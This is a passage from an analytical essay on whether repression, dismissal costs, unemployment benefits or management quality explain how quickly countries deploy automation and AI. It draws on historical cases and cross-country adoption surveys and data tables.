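Some evidence from England supports the view. *Inclusive Institutions and Economic Development* (Curci and Rosenberg, 2022) compares towns that belonged to the king in the Middle Ages with towns that belonged to other lords. The royal towns won more self-government and were more likely to have a trading guild, and by 1600 they held more markets and fairs. But from 1720 onward they were less likely to adopt steam engines. In 1838, parishes near royal towns had 1.6 fewer textile mills than parishes near other towns, against an average of about 2.4. Royal towns also had more industrial protests between 1756 and 1830, and among the royal towns, those with larger electorates adopted less of the new technology.

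Curci and Rosenberg's explanation is that elections and self-government taught workers to organize, and organized workers drove the factories elsewhere. The work is preliminary, and other explanations are possible. For instance, royal towns were about 2.5 kilometers farther from coal on average, although the economists control for other differences between the towns.

If Curci and Rosenberg are right, workers with a political voice slowed technology where they lived, which is half of the coercion view. Their study doesn't show the other half, that force would have sped it up, because every town was under the same Parliament and army. Mill owners didn't need soldiers to get around the royal towns, since they could build in a village. The study also doesn't show that Britain as a whole mechanized more slowly, because a mill counted as missing near one town may have opened near another.

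### South Korea and Taiwan

Taiwan's government banned strikes under martial law, which lasted from 1949 to 1987. In South Korea, a 1971 emergency law required official approval for collective bargaining and in effect outlawed strikes. Both countries industrialized quickly during these years. South Korean manufacturing employed about 600,000 people in 1963 and almost 3 million in 1980. In Taiwan, the share of workers in manufacturing roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and 1980, to about a third.

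People often cite these cases to argue that coercion helps an economy modernize, but the cases involved little job displacement. Most of the new factory workers came from farms or had just left school, and few were losing a trade to a machine. They wanted better pay, shorter hours and safer work. The two governments were mostly suppressing a dispute over wages, so the cases provide little evidence about whether a state can force through a technology that takes people's jobs.

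Keeping wages down can even slow automation. Suppose a machine costs a firm 100 a year and does the work of five people. The firm will buy it if each worker costs more than 20 a year, but not if the government holds the wage at 15. In South Korea, thousands of strikes followed the move to democracy in 1987, and wages rose fast. The country now uses more industrial robots per factory worker than any other. Its car and electronics industries would probably have bought many of them anyway, but free unions and elections clearly did not prevent automation.

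Factory jobs in South Korea grew about fivefold in 17 years, so nobody can tell how much of the calm there was due to the police. Frey thinks rising living standards made repression easier to sustain, but if so, they also made it less necessary. Japan industrialized rapidly in the 1950s and 1960s with elections and legal unions, so this kind of growth did not require repression.

### Layoffs from China's state firms

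China's reform of its state firms in the late 1990s involved job losses on a scale few governments have attempted. Employment in the state sector fell from about 110 million in 1997 to about 69 million in 2003. By the government's count, state firms laid off about 28 million people between 1998 and 2003. Most of the others who left the state sector retired, found other work or stayed at firms that changed owners.

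The government offered considerable support alongside the layoffs. Laid-off workers could spend up to three years in a re-employment center, usually run by their old firm. The center paid them a living allowance, kept up their social insurance contributions and was supposed to help them find work. People who left it without a job could claim unemployment benefit and, if their household was poor enough, a minimum income payment. The number of city residents receiving this payment rose from about 4 million in 2000 to more than 20 million in 2002. Many families had also bought their apartments from their employers at low prices.

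Many people did not get this help. The economists John Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai surveyed five large cities at the end of 2001 and found unemployment of at least 10% in all of them. People without work got most of their support from relatives.

Protests were common in the old industrial cities of northeast China. In the spring of 2002 tens of thousands of workers marched in Liaoyang and Daqing, mainly over unpaid wages, pensions and severance pay. The police arrested the leaders in Liaoyang, and a court sentenced two of them to four and seven years in prison. Elsewhere officials often ended a protest by paying part of what a firm owed, so the state relied on payments as well as force.

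The effect on technology was indirect. The government wanted to get rid of firms that lost money, and new machines did not cause most of the layoffs. The cotton industry comes closest to a case of layoffs tied to new technology. The government had it scrap some 10 million old spindles and cut more than a million jobs, and the mills that survived could invest in better equipment.

The Chinese case is stronger evidence for the coercion view than the other two, because the losses were enormous and the government carried out its plan. But the government relied on police, payments and a booming private sector together, and its decision to pay for the centers suggests that it did not think the police would be enough. Losses on this scale also did not require an authoritarian state. After reunification, an elected German government presided over a fall in East German employment of about a third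 within roughly four years, and it paid for very large transfers to the people affected. The two governments differed in how much they spent and how they treated protesters, but both carried out their restructuring.

### Rulers who fear unrest more than voters

The more general objection is that rulers without elections may have the most to fear from displaced workers. The Austrian emperor Francis I blocked new factories in Vienna in the early 19th century and banned the import of new technology. According to FEPS, Frey treats this as a typical case of the technology trap. He also thinks China's craft guilds delayed industrialization there by two centuries.

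The Chinese example is weaker than the Austrian one because Francis I used his power to stop technology, while a state that gives in to guilds may lack the power to overrule them. A supporter of the coercion view could say that China under its last dynasty was not coercive enough.

An autocrat can be more cautious about deployment than an elected president because he may have more to lose if he falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler gains 10 from a deployment through higher tax revenue or a stronger army. Unrest removes him from office with probability q, in which case he loses V, so he allows the deployment only if 10 is more than q × V. An elected president who angers workers might have a 20% chance of losing office, but he can retire comfortably, so V is only 40. His expected loss is 8, and he allows the deployment. An autocrat might have only a 2% chance of falling, but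 he could lose his fortune and his life, so V is 1,000. His expected loss is 20, and he blocks the deployment.

Force helps the autocrat by lowering the risk, q. If his police can get it below 1%, he goes ahead with deployment too. The same ruler can therefore speed up deployment or hold it back, depending on how reliable his police are and how widespread the anger is. He can also switch quickly, because with V at 1,000 a small change in q is enough.

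Austria and Britain made opposite choices about mechanization at a time when ordinary workers could not vote in either country, so the type of government cannot explain the difference by itself. In Frey's account, the British elite profited from the machines and worried about foreign rivals, which gave it more to gain from allowing them. A government that believes it is in an AI race may likewise have more to gain from deployment and accept more unrest to get it. However, Scanlon (2026) argues in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* that Beijing's concern for stable employment limits how fast China adopts AI.

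### When coercion would speed deployment

A coercive state can be expected to deploy faster only if its rulers want the technology enough to risk unrest, the police and soldiers obey them, and protests stay local enough to contain. The Swing riots, for example, did not stay local enough to meet this last condition.

Force also works against only some kinds of resistance. Police can clear a picket line or protect a warehouse. They are much less useful against a farmer who decides a machine isn't worth the trouble, or an office worker who keeps doing a task by hand and says the new software makes mistakes.

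In all three historical cases, factory towns, export industries and minimum income payments gave displaced people other work or income, so fewer had a reason to resist and repression was easier. None of these cases involved a government trying to displace millions of workers by force alone in a stagnant economy.

Firms must also believe that the state will not punish them. Where the government has recently punished successful companies, managers might reasonably wait until they are sure that officials want them to replace staff, and officials might wait until they are sure that their superiors want this too.

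Finally, coercion can speed up deployment only where there is resistance to suppress. A ban on strikes does not speed it up where employers cut jobs by hiring fewer people, as they mostly have with AI so far.

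## The view that the cost of dismissal decides

Social insurance and repression both keep displaced workers from blocking a technology. But a firm may hold back even without opposition, because dismissing its staff would cost more than the technology would save. People who take this view think employment protection affects the speed of deployment more than generous benefits do. A manager deciding whether to try AI has to consider the cost of dismissals whether the project fails or succeeds.

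Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, make the most detailed recent case for this view. They argue that Europe lags in technology mainly because failure is too expensive for its large companies. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, took up the idea in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

### What dismissal costs a firm

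Suppose an insurer can replace claims handlers who each earn 50,000 euros a year with an AI system that costs 20,000 euros a year per handler replaced. The firm saves 30,000 euros a year per job. If dismissing a handler costs three months' salary, the savings cover that cost in five months. If it costs seven months' salary, they take about a year, and if it costs 31 months' salary, they take more than four years, by which time the software may be obsolete.

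Even at 31 months, the insurer can use the system. It can wait for handlers to quit or retire and not replace them, which costs nothing. But if 8% leave every year, about half the department is still there after eight years.

Severance is only part of the cost, because the firm also pays wages while it negotiates. Coatanlem and Coste found that companies in about 170 German restructuring plans from the last ten years expected to need 4.3 years on average, weighted by plan size. Only 11% expected to finish within a year, whereas American companies usually need weeks or months. In France, officials can reject a company's plan for a large layoff, and the negotiations then start again. In Germany, France and Italy, dismissed workers can ask a court to decide whether the company's economic situation justified the layoffs.

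German companies often secure job cuts by promising not to dismiss the remaining employees. In 2020 the carmaker Opel agreed to cut 2,100 jobs by the end of 2021 and to protect the remaining employees from dismissal until 2025. Two further cuts of 1,000 jobs each would extend the protection to 2027 and then to 2029. Some companies, however, cut jobs more slowly than they need to. The steelmaker Salzgitter planned to take ten years to cut 500 to 800 jobs through early retirement, although it expected 30% of its staff to retire by 2030.

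Hiring after dismissals can be difficult too. Many European countries oblige a company to offer new jobs to the people it dismissed, for periods ranging from six months in Finland to 15 months in Poland. A company that wants to replace one kind of engineer with another risks a court deciding that the jobs are similar enough for the rule to apply.

However, costly dismissal also gives a firm a reason to automate. If the insurer hires a claims handler, it may one day have to pay 31 months' salary to dismiss them, a cost it avoids by using software instead. Strict employment protection could therefore slow the use of AI to replace current staff and speed up its use in place of new hires. This would fit the pattern in France, where firms have hired fewer young people but contract terminations have not risen.

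### Projects that fail

Coatanlem and Coste focus more on the cost of failure. They imagine software projects that each cost 20 million euros to develop and are worth 400 million if they succeed. When one fails, the company has to dismiss the staff of a business with 100 million in revenue, which costs 19 million in the United States and 85 million in Germany. If four out of five projects fail, five American projects make a total profit of 224 million, while five German ones lose 40 million.

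The result depends heavily on when the company gives up. In Coatanlem and Coste's example, it dismisses as many people after a failure as it would employ after a success. If it instead stopped after a year in which it spent the 20 million entirely on staff, each German failure would cost about 42 million in dismissals, and the five projects would make about 130 million. By their own figures, a German company breaks even at a failure rate of about 78%, and an American one at about 91%. German companies therefore have a handicap, but a smaller one than Coatanlem and Coste suggest when they write that German companies can't pursue projects that fail more than half the time.

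### Months of salary, from company accounts

No government publishes what companies pay to dismiss people, so Coatanlem and Coste estimated it from the accounts of listed companies. They examined about 250 restructuring plans, mostly with more than 100 job cuts. For each plan, they took the employee-related cost, leaving out items such as factory closures, and divided it by the number of jobs cut in the country concerned, then by the company's average monthly salary.

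For the chipmaker Infineon, they divided the 140 million euros that the company reported for a plan it announced in May 2024 by 500 German layoffs, which gives 280,000 euros per job. That is about 50 months of Infineon's average salary of 67,000 euros a year.

The figure of 500 cuts is questionable. Ersen and Murray, in *Infineon cuts jobs and revenue guidance after Q3 miss*, reported for Reuters that August that a savings program announced in May would cut 1,400 jobs worldwide and move another 1,400 to cheaper countries. If the 140 million covered all 1,400 cuts, each cost 100,000 euros, or 18 months' salary. The German cuts probably cost more than the others, so the true German figure could be anywhere between 18 months' salary and the figure based on 500 cuts. Infineon's chief executive ruled out forced redundancies in Germany, according to TelecomLead's *Infineon to cut 1,400 jobs as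 it lowers revenue target again*, so the money there presumably went to people who agreed to leave.

Coatanlem and Coste based their national averages on the roughly 140 plans they found credible, giving more weight to larger layoffs.

| Country | Plans in the average | Cost per job, in months of average salary |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 4 | 2.5 |
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 |
| United States | 22 | 7 |
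| Sweden | 16 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 |
| Germany | 18 | 31 |
| Netherlands | 17 | 31 |
| France | 15 | 38 |
| Italy | 16 | 52 |
| Spain | 12 | 63 |

The numbers at both ends of the table are the least reliable. Spanish plans range from 2 months' salary at the energy company Holaluz to 157 at Vodafone, and the sample has many banks and former state monopolies, which tend to pay older staff generously to retire. Coatanlem and Coste write that in their business experience Italian layoffs cost 24 to 30 months' salary, about half their estimate. All four Swiss plans also covered other countries.

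The Danish average counts as zero several plans for which the company reported no cost. Two of these were layoffs of 1,000 and 1,300 people at the drug company Novo Nordisk. When Novo Nordisk announced about 9,000 job cuts in September 2025, some 5,000 of them in Denmark, it expected one-off costs of about 8 billion kroner, or nearly 900,000 kroner (120,000 euros) per job. That figure may include more than payments to staff, but it is hard to reconcile with an average of about three months' salary.

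The best evidence that the gap is real comes from Vallourec, a French maker of steel tubes that published separate figures for each country. It paid 38 months' salary per job in France, 39 and 25 months in two German layoffs, and 2.3 months in the United States. Because these figures all come from one company, differences between companies can't explain the gap, although differences in length of service might explain some of it.

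### Research spending is not deployment

Coatanlem and Coste then compared these costs with what each country's technology and biotech companies spend on research. This spending was 1.6% of GDP in the United States, 0.6% in Germany and 0.1% in Italy and Spain. Denmark, Switzerland and Sweden were well above Germany. A curve based on dismissal costs alone accounts for 93% of the variation between countries. They infer that if costs in Europe's largest economies fell from over 30 months to about three, companies might spend another 300 billion euros a year on research.

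That is a lot to infer from about ten countries. Denmark and Switzerland are small and have some of the world's largest drug companies, so a few firms largely determine their position. The data also list research under the country where a company has its headquarters, although Roche and Novartis do much of theirs outside Switzerland.

Research spending is also closer to frontier development than to deployment. A Danish drug company's research spending doesn't show whether Danish insurers use AI to process claims. Dismissal costs affect the two decisions differently, because a research manager worries about having to dismiss 300 newly hired engineers if a project fails, while an insurer with working AI worries about having to dismiss the clerks it already employs.

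The reform that Coatanlem and Coste propose would help the research manager much more than the insurer. They want to relax dismissal rules only for roughly the top 10% of earners, which in Germany means people paid more than 6,079 euros a month. Most clerks earn less than that, so replacing them would cost as much as before.

Coatanlem and Coste also use the American technology industry as an example of fast restructuring. Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023 and completed them by the end of March. Meta cut about a quarter of its staff in six months, then hired about 10,000 engineers and greatly increased its spending on AI computing. Coatanlem and Coste present this as a reaction to ChatGPT, but Meta announced its first 11,000 cuts on November 9, 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Cheap dismissal still made Meta's later shift to AI easier.

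The two men had been campaigning on the issue since 2023, before they collected this data. Their funding came from the foundation to which Coste belongs and a French sister fund, whose donors include Henri Seydoux, founder of the drone maker Parrot, and Louis Gallois, a former head of Airbus. Their campaigning and funding are reasons to check their choices, such as the 500 at Infineon, which is possible because they have put their calculations online.

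### How flexicurity works

Flexicurity is the Danish combination of easy dismissal, generous unemployment benefits and active labor market policy. Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist, says that under this system a company that restructures bears a fairly modest share of the cost of adjustment, and the government helps people into new work.

A Danish company that wants to dismiss staff documents its decision, informs the employees' representatives and the regional labor market council, and gives written notice. The notice period usually depends on length of service. Collective agreements, which cover about 80% of employees, may add conditions. But courts and officials don't question the business reasons, and lawsuits are rare.

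The dismissed worker can then claim benefits if she has joined an unemployment insurance fund. Membership is voluntary and costs around 500 kroner (67 euros) a month, according to Øresunddirekt's *Danish unemployment insurance funds*, and public money covers part of the funds' costs. The main conditions, according to the Danish government's guide, borger.dk's *Unemployment benefits*, are that she has been a member for at least a year and, in 2026, has earned at least 286,632 kroner over the past three years. She can then receive up to 90% of her former pay for two years within a three-year period, and each hour she works adds two hours of benefits. In return, she has to register at a job center, have an approved CV within two weeks, keep a log of her applications and be ready to start a job at a day's notice.

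Only low earners get close to 90% of their old salary, because benefits are capped. According to *Unemployment benefits*, a guide by 3F, one of Denmark's largest unions, the maximum in 2026 is 22,041 kroner (about 2,950 euros) a month, which a worker reaches at a salary of 26,620 kroner. A claims handler who earned 40,000 kroner therefore gets 55%, and an engineer who earned 70,000 gets 31%, excluding any supplement in the first three months.

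Coatanlem and Coste put the cap on Danish unemployment benefits at roughly 21,000 euros a month, apparently mistaking kroner for euros. The error matters because they recommend the Danish model specifically for high earners, whose income it protects least. They expect these workers to find new jobs within months, but that may be less likely if AI reduces demand for their skills.

Denmark insures some people whom most systems leave out. Self-employed people can join an unemployment insurance fund. Graduates who join within two weeks of finishing their studies and meet a language or work requirement can draw benefits for up to a year, starting one month after they finish. In 2025 a graduate under 30 without dependents could get up to about 15,000 kroner a month at first and about 10,000 after three months. These benefits would give some protection to graduates who can't find a first job because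 employers are using AI.

Swiss employers have even more freedom. They don't have to justify a dismissal, as long as the reason isn't on a short list of abusive ones, and in most cases they owe no severance. Notice is one to three months. Unemployment insurance pays 70 or 80% of former earnings, with a much higher cap than Denmark's, so a Swiss engineer keeps far more of her income than a Danish one.

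The United States has cheap dismissal too, but its benefits are shorter and vary by state. Germany has fairly generous benefits and expensive dismissal. Governments can evidently set dismissal rules and benefits separately, so researchers can in principle tell their effects apart. If the cost of dismissal determines how fast employers deploy AI that replaces workers, Denmark, Switzerland and the United States should all be quick, and Germany should be slow. If Frey is right that secure workers accept machines, the United States should face more resistance than Germany. Evidence from Denmark alone can't distinguish the two views because both predict fast deployment there.

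### Denmark's reforms in the 1990s

Coatanlem and Coste try to show that flexicurity caused Danish research to grow. They date the modern system to 1994, when Denmark began its active labor market policies, and to a further reform in 1998. Unemployment fell from about 12.5% in 1993 to 5.7% in 1999. Private research spending rose by 125% over eight years, compared with 60% in the United States and 40% in Germany. The change around 1995 looks even sharper in biotech and pharmaceuticals.

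But these reforms did not make dismissal cheaper. Danish employers could already dismiss people easily. The reforms required unemployed people to take part in training and job programs, and shortened the period for which they could draw benefits. If the reforms did increase research spending, this would be better evidence for active labor market policy than for cheap dismissal. Finland's research spending grew just as fast without the Danish reforms, during the years when Nokia became the world's largest maker of mobile phones.

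Australia is a more relevant case, because it tightened its dismissal law in 2009. Research spending there fell from 2.24% of GDP in 2008 to less than 1.7% in 2022. The economy also changed in many other ways over those 14 years, including the end of a mining boom, so the law may have had little to do with the decline.

### The trade unions' reply

Economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, made a similar argument in its 2025 *Economic Outlook*, naming strict employment protection as a possible key reason continental Europe lags in high technology. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, responded in May 2026 with *Employment Protection Works*. It attributes the gap to Europe's fragmented capital markets, its shortage of venture capital and the scale of American public research. It also notes that countries with very different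 levels of job protection often have similarly low levels of AI investment.

Coatanlem and Coste have a partial answer. They write that capital markets and public support for research do not differ fundamentally between Germany, Denmark and Switzerland, so these can't explain why the three countries differ. But the presence of a few very large drug companies could explain it. The unions' point is stronger for AI, because most research in Denmark and Switzerland is on drugs.

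TUAC also argues that high staff turnover can slow the adoption of technologies that depend on experience. This is plausible for AI. An experienced claims handler knows which of an AI system's answers are wrong, and she may be more willing to teach colleagues to use the system if she doesn't expect to lose her job because of it.

However, one study that the unions cite supports the other side. OECD researchers found that in the five years after Italy weakened job protection at firms with more than 15 employees in 2015, productivity at those firms rose by an average of 1% a year. The unions emphasize that labor's share of income fell by up to 0.7% over the same period, which is a good reason to object to the reform but not evidence that it failed to raise productivity.

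### Works councils and new technology

In Germany, employees at a workplace can elect a works council to represent them to management. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. Courts interpret this rule broadly, so it covers most software that records what users do. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, so the council can delay a system and change its terms but usually can't ban it. Since 2021 the law has also made it easier for councils to bring in an expert when they have to assess AI.

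In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg considered how far this right extends. A medical technology company had let its employees use ChatGPT and issued guidelines, and the works council asked the court to make the company block the site until the two sides had an agreement. The court refused because the employees used ChatGPT in a web browser through private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed, and because the guidelines only concerned how they did their work.

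The ruling leaves the council's power over more serious deployment mostly intact. An employer that buys an AI system, connects it to its own files and records each employee's use will normally need an agreement with the council. The law may therefore push companies toward casual use, which raises the adoption rate without much changing how they work.

Research on whether worker representation slows technology has mixed results. Belloc, Burdin and Landini compared more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023). Workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and AI tools for analyzing data. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes found in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019) that German workplaces with a works council had less digital technology overall, but more where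 many employees did physically demanding work. A council that can negotiate over dismissals might well welcome a machine that lifts heavy parts and resist one that does office work.

Other evidence suggests that firms automate partly to reduce workers' bargaining power. Giorgio Presidente, in *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (2023), found that countries with more labor-friendly institutions invest more in industrial robots, especially in industries where companies must make large investments they can't recover. He suggests that companies there buy robots so that workers can't demand a larger share of the returns. If he is right, strict job protection can speed deployment even without workers' agreement.

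None of these studies covers generative AI, and comparisons like these can't establish cause. Still, they make it unlikely that strong worker protection simply slows the adoption of technology.

### SAP pays to restructure

SAP, Germany's largest software company, shows that a firm can change direction despite high dismissal costs. In January 2024 it announced a restructuring to focus on AI, which eventually affected about 10,000 jobs worldwide. It said it would make most of the changes through voluntary departures and retraining. It cut 3,479 jobs in Germany, where, according to Coatanlem and Coste, about 2,800 people volunteered for early retirement and 600 for a leave program.

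SAP paid out 2.5 billion euros in 2024 and 0.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025, and it expected to pay about 0.4 billion more that year. That comes to about 320,000 euros per job. Coatanlem and Coste put SAP's worldwide average at 34 months' salary per job and guess that the average in Germany was about 59 months, but they left SAP out of their German average because this estimate was too uncertain.

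The program took about a year and a half, far less than the German average of 4.3 years. SAP kept hiring during the program and had slightly more employees at the end of 2024 than at the beginning. It could afford this because it had about 34 billion euros in revenue that year. A smaller insurer with the same dismissal costs would more likely wait for its claims handlers to retire.

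## The view that skills and management matter more, and the cross-country data

An insurer that could dismiss its claims handlers at no cost might still not replace them with AI, because its records are on paper, its managers have never tried the software, or nobody on its staff can tell a good answer from a bad one. Skeptics about absorption capacity think obstacles like these explain most of the difference in AI use between countries. On their view, Danish firms use AI more than Romanian firms because more Danes work at a computer, have had recent training and have well-organized employers, while unemployment benefits and dismissal law explain little of the gap.

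### Exposure and adoption in 35 countries

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Interviewers asked them in person, mostly in the first half of 2024, whether at work they used AI that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations, giving ChatGPT as an example. Overall, 12% said yes, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

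These shares partly reflect the jobs people have. Luxembourg is a financial center, so it would have many AI users even if its bankers were no keener on AI than bankers elsewhere. Henseke therefore also compares countries by what he calls the exposure–adoption slope, which is how steeply AI use rises within a country from the least to the most exposed occupations. He rates an occupation's exposure by how many of its workers do tasks that a language model could speed up considerably. IT professionals rank at the top and refuse workers near the bottom.

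Suppose 2% of cleaners use AI in each of two countries, but 40% of IT workers use it in one and only 8% in the other. AI use rises more steeply with job exposure in the first country, because people there use AI when it suits their work. Across Europe, use rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of jobs to almost 25% in the most exposed fifth. In Romania and Portugal, use barely rose with exposure, so even people in highly exposed jobs rarely used AI.

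Henseke then looked for national characteristics that go with a steep slope. The strongest by far was the share of workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. After he held computer use constant, the correlation was 0.49 for the share of workers who had received training in the past year, 0.41 for the amount of abstract work in the average job, and only 0.04 for output per worker. Richer countries therefore seem to be ahead mainly because more of their people work at computers.

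Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for. Computer use accounts for about 77% of the differences in slope, and training for about a quarter of the rest, or 5% of the total. Everything else accounts for about 17%, which seems to leave little room for absorption capacity.

But computers also replaced workers, including typists and bookkeepers. If good benefits or cheap dismissal made it easier for a country to computerize in the 1980s and 1990s, absorption capacity may have contributed to the 0.88, and holding computer use constant would hide its effect. Henseke's data can't settle this, because they don't show why some countries have more computers at work than others.

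He also did not test unemployment benefits or dismissal law. Anyone could test benefits by comparing each country's replacement rate with its slope. With only 35 countries, though, a correlation weaker than about 0.34 would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the test could easily miss a modest effect.

Another of his results is relevant to the coercion view. He found that, among employees in the same occupation, AI use rose more steeply with exposure for those whose employers consult them about objectives and work processes. This held after he controlled for education and type of work. It fits the trade unions' argument that giving workers a say helps the adoption of new technology, though employers who consult their staff may simply be better run. Across countries, the link was too weak to be statistically significant.

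### Why Americans use AI more at work

For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers online in the United States and six European countries. In January and February 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in the European countries, where the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. American users also spent more time using it. AI use took up 5.2% of all working hours in the United States, about twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

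The economists then estimated how much of this gap would remain if Europeans had the same ages, education, occupations, industries and firm sizes as Americans. The gap averaged 10.9 percentage points over their two survey rounds, and these characteristics accounted for 55% of it. About two-thirds of that share came from occupation, industry and firm size. With American characteristics, Sweden would have closed its gap entirely, while the United Kingdom's would have widened.

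Most of the remaining gap disappeared when the economists also considered whether employers encourage their staff to use AI. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor AI training, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not. With encouragement included, the economists could account for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in the United Kingdom.

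Well-managed firms were more likely to encourage workers to use AI. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes people for performance rather than length of service, and acts on consistently poor performance. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. Similarly, according to official British statistics, 2% of firms in the worst-managed tenth used AI in 2023, compared with 20% in the best-managed tenth.

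Bick and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Like Henseke, they did not test benefits, dismissal law or union strength. But answers to their question about poor performers partly depend on dismissal law, since dismissal is one way an employer can respond. Where dismissal takes months of negotiation, workers will more often say that nothing happens to poor performers. Part of what the economists measure as good management may therefore be weak employment protection.

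The cost of dismissing workers could also affect how much employers encourage AI use. Suppose AI saves 100 claims handlers a tenth of their time. An insurer that can easily cut the team to 90 saves ten salaries. An insurer that can't benefits only if it has more claims to process or other work for the handlers, so it has less reason to promote AI. If this is common, encouragement explains the gap only as the last step before adoption, and the economists would still need to explain why American employers encourage AI more.

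The survey contains a hint that dismissal law matters. American workers used AI systematically more than Europeans only in workplaces with more than ten employees. Germany's general law against unfair dismissal does not apply to most workplaces with ten or fewer employees, and Italian law protects workers less in small firms. So the American lead appears at roughly the workplace size where European dismissal law becomes stricter. But formal management matters more in larger workplaces too, so the evidence is also consistent with the skeptics' view.

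### Microsoft's count of AI users

Microsoft publishes the broadest international comparison, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. It takes anonymous data on the use of its own products and adjusts them for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. The estimate is probably least reliable where people mostly use phones or other companies' software, because Microsoft has to infer more.

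In the second quarter of 2026, generative AI use was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore, 40.6% in South Korea, 33.0% in the United States and 32.3% in Germany, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The world average was 18.8%, one percentage point higher than in the first quarter. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that France was fourth at 49.6%, Spain sixth at 45.1% and the United Kingdom eighth at 43.7%.

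Microsoft's explanation resembles the skeptics'. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leading countries' high use to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI. South Korea is the best evidence that something other than labor institutions can matter a great deal. Its rate of AI use rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes part of the earlier growth to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was much better at Korean than its predecessors. It is hard to see how benefits or dismissal law could have raised use by ten points in less than a year.

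However, Microsoft's figures conflict with the worker surveys. Microsoft puts France far ahead of the United States, but Bick and colleagues found that American workers used AI more than workers in France and the other five European countries, both at work and outside it. Part of the difference may come from students and people without jobs, whom only Microsoft counts. But these groups would have to use AI far more in France than in the United States to explain all of it, so at least one of the measures is probably wrong about France.

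### Firms that use AI

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, coordinates a yearly survey that asks firms with at least ten employees which of several AI technologies they use. Bick and colleagues report that 20% of firms in the EU used at least one in 2025, up from 8% in 2021 and 14% in 2024. The share was more than 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, 26% in Germany, and less than 10% in countries including Poland, Greece and Romania. Part of the latest increase may be because the survey began to cover tools that generate images, video and sound in 2025.

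The leading countries have pulled further ahead since 2021, and the ranking has changed little. This suggests that whatever holds a country back changes slowly. Skills and management change slowly, but so do dismissal law and benefits.

Estimates of AI use among American firms depend heavily on the survey question. In November 2025, 17% of firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI in any of their business functions. Bick and colleagues estimate that about 34% would count as users under the European survey's questions. They also cite a survey of senior executives that puts the share at 78%. The gap between the lowest and highest of these estimates is larger than the gap in AI use between Denmark and Romania.

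### Eleven countries compared

The table combines Microsoft's estimates for the first quarter of 2026, the early 2026 survey by Bick and colleagues, and Eurostat's 2025 survey. The American figure for firms is the 34% estimate. The benefits figure is the basic legal rate for an employee who qualifies, which most countries cap. Dismissal costs are Coatanlem and Coste's estimates from company accounts, in months of salary. A dash means the survey or estimate does not cover the country.

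| Country | People using AI (%) | Workers using AI at work (%) | Firms using AI (%) | Unemployment benefit | Dismissal cost (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70 | – | – | 60% of basic pay, up to 3 months | – |
| Singapore | 63 | – | – | No insurance; modest payments for lower earners, up to 6 months | – |
| France | 48 | 26–36 | Under 26 | About 57%, up to 18 months for most | 38 |
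| United Kingdom | 42 | 36 | – | Low flat payment, up to 6 months | 18 |
| South Korea | 37 | – | – | 60%, 4 to 9 months | – |
| Sweden | 36 | 26–36 | Over 35 | Up to 80%, about 14 months | 10 |
| United States | 31 | 43 | 34 | About 50%, usually up to 6 months | 7 |
| Denmark | 31 | – | Over 35 | Up to 90%, 2 years | 3 |
| Germany | 31 | 26–36 | 26 | 60–67% of net pay, usually up to 1 year | 31 |
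| Italy | 30 | 26 | Under 26 | Up to 75%, 2 years | 52 |
| China | Outside top 25 | – | – | Flat payment below the minimum wage, up to 2 years | – |

China's place in the table is the least certain. It is not among Microsoft's top 25 countries, the last of which had 30.2%, so it should be at or below that level. But the China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the official statistics on internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the whole population. Chinese people mostly use Chinese AI products, often on phones, and Microsoft's data may miss much of this use.

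Countries with more generous benefits do not tend to have a larger share of AI users. The two countries with the highest shares offer some of the weakest support in the table, although both are small, rich and highly connected, and most workers in the Emirates are foreigners whose right to stay usually depends on a job. The United States, Denmark and Germany are the most useful comparison because each combines dismissal costs and benefits differently, and their shares of AI users were almost the same, at 31.3%, 31.2% and 31.1%.

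Higher dismissal costs aren't associated with fewer AI users either. Among the ten countries for which Coatanlem and Coste estimated dismissal costs, which include Switzerland, the Netherlands and Spain, those with higher costs tend to have slightly more AI users in Microsoft's figures, with a correlation of about 0.34. The correlation isn't statistically significant, since with ten countries it would have to exceed about 0.63, and it falls to 0.15 without Spain.

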